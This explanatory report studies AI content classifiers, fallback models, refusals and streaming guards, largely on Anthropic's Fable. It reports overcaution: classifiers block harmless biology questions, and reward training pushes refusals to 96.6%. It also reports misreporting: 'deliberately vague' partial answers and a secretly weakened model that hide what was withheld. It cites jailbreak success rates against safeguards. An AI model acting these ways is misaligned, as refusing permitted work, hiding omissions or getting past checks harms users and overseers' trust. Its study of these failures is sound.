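One blocked question described a change in the environment that favoured the tallest giraffes. Another asked how long muscles take to rebuild an energy store after intense exercise. The rates are rough because each subject had only 15 questions, but a classifier that blocks all 15 school biology questions in a sample probably blocks at least 80% of such questions.

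Whether these blocks were mistakes depends on how "false positive" is defined. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology blocked, so the classifier was doing roughly what Anthropic intended. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. The giraffe question might not have met that definition in June, but it is a false positive in the usual sense because it is harmless.

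Outside evaluators also found high fallback rates on technical tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index and 35% in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's 5% because the tests contain far more advanced science and computing than ordinary use does.

The tests also show that falling back to Opus can produce much higher scores than refusing. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the blocked questions and 56% when the evaluator counted each block as a failure. Falling back can lower scores more on tasks where Fable's extra ability matters. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, 20.9% of attempts fell back to Opus. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Fable lost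 most of its lead over Opus even though only a fifth of attempts fell back, but differences this small could partly be due to chance.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends the design by arguing that Anthropic would not have released the model without these safeguards, so users would have gotten Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. Anthropic makes a similar argument, estimating that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is a good argument for programmers and historians, but it is weaker for biologists, who got Opus for most of their work even after the release.

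### The August retraining

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment on the changes, generated new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions.

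Fable still passes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, because the same request can come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme. Developers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. Since the wording of a request may not reveal its purpose, Anthropic checks the user instead, and offers verified life science organisations access to its models with looser biology safeguards.

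By September, Anthropic counted biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It had also started charging for biology requests that the classifiers block before Fable answers. These requests had been free in June. A user whose harmless biology question triggers the classifier now pays for both the blocked request and Opus's answer.

### What is known about misses

Anthropic said it had verified that the new biology classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not publish a miss rate for either version.

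An 85% cut in fallbacks does not by itself show that a classifier has improved. In the invented example in the first section, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts flags by 86% but increases missed harmful outputs from 300 to 3,000. Anthropic did much more than move a threshold, and rewriting the rules should have helped the classifier tell school biology from weapons research. Anthropic could show that it did by reporting how many of a fixed set of dangerous requests each version caught.

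Anthropic has published more about cybersecurity. When Fable attempted ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, a miss rate of 0.7%. The classifiers have many chances to flag a long attempt, so this rate may not apply to a single question. The flag came after 27 turns on average, and the number of flagged attempts does not show how much Fable had achieved by then. However, Anthropic reports that in its cyber evaluations at launch, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress.

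Anthropic reports that, of 10,000 prompts written to get past safeguards, 4.4% succeeded with the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers in place and 86% succeeded without them. These figures are for a different model from Claude Fable and an older classifier design.

### The restriction that users could not see

Anthropic's launch announcement left out a fourth restriction, which appeared only in the 319-page system card. It applied to requests about building frontier (the most advanced) language models, such as requests to design chips or software for training them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which describes interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests. Fable would still answer, but less well, and the user would get no notice.

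News reports, including *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), described the first version as a silent switch to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's revised system card, it instead changed Fable's own capabilities while the model was running. Early prototypes repeatedly made the model's reasoning fail, although before launch Anthropic had dealt with the effects it was tracking.

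Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic later added that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States in AI chips and software.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow AI development, the company with the best model should stop using it to build new ones and let everyone else use it. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. When Anthropic later decided to make the restriction visible, Willison welcomed the decision but wanted the company to drop the category altogether.

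Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days of the launch. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as biology and cybersecurity requests already did. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation of its original choice in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to find its limits, and that making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard could be narrower, so the company could release it quickly with "very few false positives". Anthropic called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also warned that users might now see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, according to Fortune (2026).

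Announcing an intervention may well increase the number of false positives, but each one does less damage. A researcher who sees a switch to Opus can rephrase the question, use another tool or report the error. If the answer is secretly weakened instead, they may build on it or spend days looking for a mistake in their own work. They also can't report the false positive, because they don't know it happened, as with AI Dungeon's silent replacements.

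Secrecy also affected people whose requests the classifier never flagged. Anyone working on AI who got a poor answer from Fable had to wonder whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it.

Silently replacing text is easier to defend when the new text serves the user about as well as the original. Redwood's readers barely noticed when its system generated another sentence, and an AI Dungeon player on the Safe setting still gets a complete scene. But an AI researcher who pays for the most capable model wants its best answer, which Anthropic was secretly withholding.

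### When a less capable model is safer

Fallback reduces harm when the danger depends on the model's ability. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Passing a request like that to Opus cuts the chance of a working attack by about nine tenths, even before Opus's own safeguards apply. The programmer with the long file name loses much less than an attacker does, because Opus can explain an ordinary crash.

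Passing flagged requests to a less capable model is also a reason to set a lower threshold than if the application refused them. A false positive then gives the user a slightly weaker answer, which is a smaller loss than no answer. This makes λ, the number of false positives considered as bad as one miss in the first section's formula for expected loss, larger, so it is worth flagging more requests.

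Anthropic has to repeat the comparison for each new model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable at the long research tasks that cause most concern in biology, so it needs no biology fallback. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable's, and its flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Opus 5 does have a fallback in cybersecurity, where some requests go to Opus 4.8.

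Fallback doesn't help when text is equally harmful whichever model writes it. A death threat that a man sends to his ex-wife frightens her just as much if a weaker model wrote it. A sexual story about a child is also just as harmful, and so is a character's message encouraging a suicidal user to "come home". A less capable model might even handle the last case worse, because it may be less likely to notice that "home" means death.

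Anthropic's tests found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Instead of switching models, the company mostly corrected this by changing the instructions that its app gives the model, and it plans to improve the training of future models. OpenAI's router does switch models for people in acute distress, but it chooses one better suited to the conversation.

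A single piece of fiction can raise both kinds of concern. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a chemist makes a nerve agent and tests it on a prisoner. Passing the request to a less capable model such as Opus reduces the risk that the chemist's method would work, because that model is less likely to get the details right. But Opus could still write the cruelty to the prisoner, so the application has to decide whether its readers should see it.

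## How people respond to refusals, warnings and replaced text

Anthropic tells Claude users when a flagged request goes to another model. Users of many other AI tools learn much less about what a filter did or why. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' written policies with users' accounts of being blocked.

### What companies promise and what users report

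Researchers at the University of Chicago read the policies of 14 American tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude and NovelAI. Under the policies of 12 tools, users are responsible for what the tool produces as well as for what they type. Only five tools have policies that clearly describe a way to appeal outside legal disputes, and most of those appeals are for restricted accounts, not blocked text. DreamStudio, an image generator, advises users who are unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

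*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two social media platforms, Reddit and Twitter/X, that describe appeals when they discuss moderating AI-generated posts.

Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse". They kept 1,123 posts about creative work with six tools and closely analysed a random 130 of them, along with 3,839 comments. The findings come from this sample, although the University of Chicago's summary of the study refers to "over a thousand posts".

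Users of all six tools complained that moderation ignored the context of creative work. Someone writing about a bank robber reported that Claude objected when the robber kicked puppies. A ChatGPT user pointed out that a medieval story will probably contain fighting. Another complained that whenever something bad happened to the hero in a fight scene, he instantly recovered and became a role model to everyone. The researchers attribute that kind of change to the model's training rather than a filter, but a writer who sees only the finished scene can't tell which caused it.

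Inconsistent decisions were reported for five of the six tools. Microsoft's Copilot refused to draw Batman and Catwoman getting married but drew the wedding of Nightwing and Starfire, two other comic-book heroes. Some users suspected that a tool treated them differently because of their past behaviour. Chance alone can produce a lot of inconsistency, because a generator writes something different each time. If 30% of the drafts for a prompt fail, two people who send that prompt will get different outcomes 42% of the time.

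Many users received only a generic notice or a sentence such as "I can't assist with that request." Some asked the model for a reason and got nonsense. One user was making pencil sketches of foxes when the filter blocked one picture in four, and ChatGPT replied that it didn't know why. That answer may have been accurate, because the generator has no information about a separate classifier's decision unless the application passes it on.

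Appeals worked badly too. One user waited five months to get an OpenAI account back. Another appealed to Midjourney, an image generator, and was told that its "AI moderator" had flagged the prompt as probably breaking the rules.

These posts show what can go wrong but not how often. The search terms favoured posts by people whom a filter had stopped, and the researchers counted how many tools drew each complaint, not how many users made it. They also could not check whether each blocked request was harmless. At least 58 of the 130 posts came from forums about image generators, so complaints about written fiction are only part of the sample. All the posts date from October 2024 or earlier, before the current models.

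Complaints also can't show whether silent replacement is better than refusing, because users don't report replacements they never notice, as in AI Dungeon.

### Partial answers and flat refusals

An experiment can allow a fairer comparison because the researchers decide who sees which response. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each rate eight chatbot responses. Before each response, participants read a question and were asked to imagine having a particular motive for asking it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee table book or looking for material to offend people. Each participant got four harmless motives and four malicious ones.

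GPT-4o had written the responses in advance. They were of five kinds:

| Response | What it does |
|---|---|
| Full answer | Gives specific, complete information |
| Flat refusal | Declines without a reason |
| Refusal with a reason | Declines and explains why |
| Redirection | Declines but offers related information |
| Partial answer | Gives general information and does not mention that anything is missing |

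Participants liked full answers best. Of the other four response types, partial answers did best by a wide margin. Compared with a full answer, a partial answer lowered ratings for helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with a reason and redirections fell in between. The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings overall. The ratings depended most on whether the response matched the participant's expectations.

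The transparency result is odd, because the partial answer was the only response that hid the fact that something was missing. The researchers call it "deliberately vague" and say it creates "an illusion of compliance". Participants could only rate how open the chatbot seemed, and a vague but friendly answer can seem more open than a refusal. Someone who relied on the answer and later discovered the gap might rate it differently. The experiment is good evidence for giving people the harmless part of what they asked for, but not for concealing that the rest is missing. It did not test a partial answer that ended by stating what was left out.

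Hidden refusals also occur outside experiments. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes responses from GPT-5 that imply some cooperation but don't do what the user asked. It also found that models gave inconsistent reasons for refusing similar material, mostly from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues (2024), whose results are consistent with Zheng's. People were most frustrated by unexplained refusals and more satisfied when the model did a related task instead.

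It is unclear how far these results apply to fiction. Zheng's participants played a role and read one ready-made response at a time, and none of them was in the middle of a story. General information about a sensitive subject can still be useful, but vagueness makes a fight scene worse. The five responses did not include a warning or a silently regenerated passage.

### Training the generator to give the safe part

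OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers, though not necessarily to hide that they are partial. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI had previously trained models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made the result depend too much on wording. For example, the earlier model o3 fully answered a question about how to set off a firework compound from a distance, but refused a version that asked for the same information in a more suspicious tone.

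Safe-completion training assesses the safety of the model's response rather than the request. GPT-5, which was trained this way, declined to give technical figures in answer to a question about fireworks and explained why. It then pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

During training, one model scores how well each response follows the safety policy (*s*) and another scores how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

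r = h × s.

Suppose a novelist asks for the scene in which a chemist makes a nerve agent. These invented scores show which version the training would favour:

| Response | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene with a working method | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full scene with the method left vague | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal that suggests another scene | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The reward Ball and Haupt proposed can favour text that is harmful enough for a filter to catch easily. OpenAI's reward is zero for such text, so it doesn't rely on a filter to block text that training encouraged.

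OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with another model grading the responses. GPT-5's responses were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 is also more capable, OpenAI trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. Between those two, safe-completion training improved safety on the unclear prompts and left it about the same on the others.

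Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and a response with safety advice scores at least 2. But people who compared the smaller models' responses also judged the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older model's in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the older model's.

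GPT-5's unsafe responses were also less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Training has to reward help as well as safety. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Alibaba rewarded a small model only for text that its guard model classified as safe, and the small model's refusal rate on a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 86.5%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, in which the model still refuses but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative.

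Training the generator has a clear advantage over filtering its output when the text is fiction. A classifier can only pass or fail the nerve agent scene, but a trained generator can leave out the chemistry and keep the prisoner, the dialogue and the plot. The user also doesn't have to wait for a second draft.

But a developer who uses OpenAI's model can't retrain it to apply a different policy, and the method provides no score for setting a threshold. It also leaves failures for a filter to catch. Human raters still considered about 10% of GPT-5's responses unsafe, though the prompts were much riskier than those in ordinary use. OpenAI did not report results for fiction separately. The two methods work well together because a generator that produces fewer harmful drafts makes regeneration faster and more reliable.

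### Text that appears as the model writes it

A replacement comes too late if the user has already read the original. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the same two modes that AWS offers: a default that releases text in checked chunks, and an "asynchronous filter" that shows text at once and checks it afterwards. If text fails the asynchronous filter, the signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the violation and the response stops. Microsoft recommends that the application then remove the text it has displayed. It suggests the default for public chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous filter for uses such as creative writing assistants.

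Developers have complained about the delay. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming tool, describes text from Microsoft's service arriving slowly and in big chunks. It lists switching to the asynchronous filter as a fix that some users have reported.

How much a person reads before the text disappears depends on the model's speed. A thousand-character passage is about 170 words. If the model writes 40 words a second and the user reads four, the passage is complete in about four seconds, when the user has read only 17 words. If the model writes at reading speed, the user could read all 170. Text that vanishes mid-sentence is also likely to draw the user's attention.

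Removing flagged text can also remove harmless text. In Microsoft's sample of a blocked response, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song, and the filter marks a 991-character range without identifying which words triggered it. In a story, a range that long could include several paragraphs of dialogue.

*SentGuard* shortens the wait by checking one sentence while the generator writes the next. The user sees only sentences that have passed. If checking a sentence takes less time than writing one, the displayed story stays about one sentence behind the generator.

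Alibaba's streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as it arrives and flags a response only after two suspicious tokens in a row. It is slightly less accurate than the ordinary version, which reads the full response. On tests of English responses, the 8-billion-parameter streaming model had an average F1 of 81.1%, compared with 83.9% for the ordinary model.

Alibaba tested how quickly the guard reacts by having people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. In about 86% of them, the guard first flagged a problem within that sentence. When the text also included the model's reasoning, which is less orderly, the guard detected the problem within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Even when the guard flags the right sentence, the user has already seen the start of it unless the application holds back at least that much text.

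Checking each token once also saves a lot of computation. In Alibaba's comparison, the ordinary guard reprocessed the whole response after every 32 new tokens. For a 3,200-token chapter, it would process 161,600 tokens in total, compared with 3,200 if each token were checked once.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) explains that streaming guards count a response as unsafe if they flag it at any point, so a long story gives them more chances to flag safe text by mistake. A false positive rate measured on short answers therefore probably underestimates the rate for a chapter.

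A streaming guard must also detect when a story has become harmful. To create Qwen3Guard's training labels, Alibaba cut off each harmful response at every token and had language models continue it in several ways. A token marked the start of the harm only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model classified the text so far as unsafe. The second condition matters for a scene like Redwood's charging minotaur, where the narrator may be injured in most continuations but nobody has been hurt yet.

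*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast harm instead. The guard could stop the minotaur scene before the injury appears, which is useful for content that an application must never show. But suspense depends on making readers expect harm, so the guard could also interrupt scenes where everyone escapes.

### Regenerating or warning

When text fails, an application can silently show another version or tell the user that it withheld something. None of the studies described here gave some readers silent replacements and others warnings in the same story, so any comparison has to combine evidence about each option with reasoning about how they differ.

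The best evidence for regenerating is Redwood's experiment, in which readers rated filtered sentences almost as highly as unfiltered ones even though the classifier wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless text. Regenerating can also add only a short delay. When Alibaba combined its streaming guard with the CARE method of deleting and rewriting recent text, users would have waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so the average wait in an ordinary application should be shorter.

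The evidence that wrong warnings do more harm comes from individual reports. One person in Gao's sample wrote that they got "too many warnings for nothing", became afraid to try new ideas and finally gave up on the tool. The tool was an image generator, but it is reasonable to expect a similar effect on a novelist who gets warnings for writing a murder.

The classifier's precision determines how often a warning is wrong. In the first section's example, an application that warned at every flag would, at a threshold of 0.5, wrongly interrupt 2.2 people for each person it warned correctly. At a threshold of 0.8, that ratio would fall to 0.4.

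An application can therefore use two thresholds. For example, it might regenerate the text when the score reaches 0.5 and warn the user only if the score reaches 0.8 or several drafts fail in a row. When drafts fail repeatedly, the user's plan for the scene probably conflicts with the limit, so the user needs to know.

Regenerating rejected drafts can also change the direction of a story, which is harder to notice. As an invented example, suppose the hero gets hurt in 30% of the drafts for each turn, and the filter rejects 80% of those drafts and 5% of the others. He then gets hurt in only about 8% of the turns the reader sees. Over ten turns, the chance that he gets hurt at least once falls from 97% to 58%. Any filter that rejects some events more often than others will have this effect. The change can grow because each replacement becomes part of the text that the generator continues.

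Redwood's ratings can't rule this out, because readers judged one sentence at a time. A writer who doesn't know about the filter might conclude that the model is bad at tragedy, or keep rewriting a good prompt.

An optional note about each replacement would avoid most of these problems without interrupting the scene. The application could show a small mark next to the paragraph, which readers could click to see a note such as "The filter replaced one draft for violence" and a link to the violence setting. Readers who only want the next scene could ignore the mark, and writers would know why the story keeps avoiding violence. This proposal is based on reasoning, and these studies have not tested it.

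Warnings are better when the user has to do something, such as change the request or decide whether to see a disturbing passage. When a filter is likely to be wrong, Gao and colleagues recommend warning people, hiding the text or modifying it instead of blocking it outright. On social media, a warning often covers a post that the reader can still choose to open. The users in their study complained about a different kind of warning. The one who gave up on the image generator was getting notices that seemed to accuse them of breaking a rule, and another feared that each notice counted towards a hidden limit that would lead to a ban.

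### What the message should tell the user

Suppose a classifier flags the threatening phone call in the thriller. The application could display either of these messages:

- "Your request violates our content policy."
- "We held back the next paragraph because our filter rated it as violent. The filter can be wrong. You can try another version, change your violence setting or report a mistake."

The first message implies that the writer is at fault, although the model wrote the paragraph and the flag may be a false positive. The second is accurate whether or not the filter was right, and it gives the writer a way to continue. In Zheng's study, people rated refusals that included a reason more highly than flat refusals, which supports giving a reason, but the study did not compare different wordings of a warning.

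Gao and colleagues recommend telling users whether the prompt or the output failed and which rule it may have broken. The application should insert that information from the classifier's result into a fixed message. If it instead prompts the generator to explain the decision, the generator may output a made-up reason.

A short refusal is better for sexual content involving children, because precise feedback could help someone find out what the filter misses. A person who may be suicidal needs an offer of help rather than a policy notice.

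Appeals against blocked text have to be fast, because a writer can't wait days for a decision about one paragraph. The application could immediately send the paragraph to a slower, more accurate classifier that also reads the earlier chapters. Running the same classifier on the same text again would usually repeat the error. A person should handle appeals against account bans, because a mistake there can lock someone out for months.

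Reviewing appeals takes far less work than reviewing every flag. If users appealed 5% of the 28,800 flags in the first section's example, reviewing the appeals at one minute each would take 24 hours, compared with 480 hours for all the flags. With the users' permission, the developer could add the disputed passages to the labelled sample used for setting thresholds. The sample would still need passages that nobody disputed, because users rarely appeal against harmful text that the filter let through.
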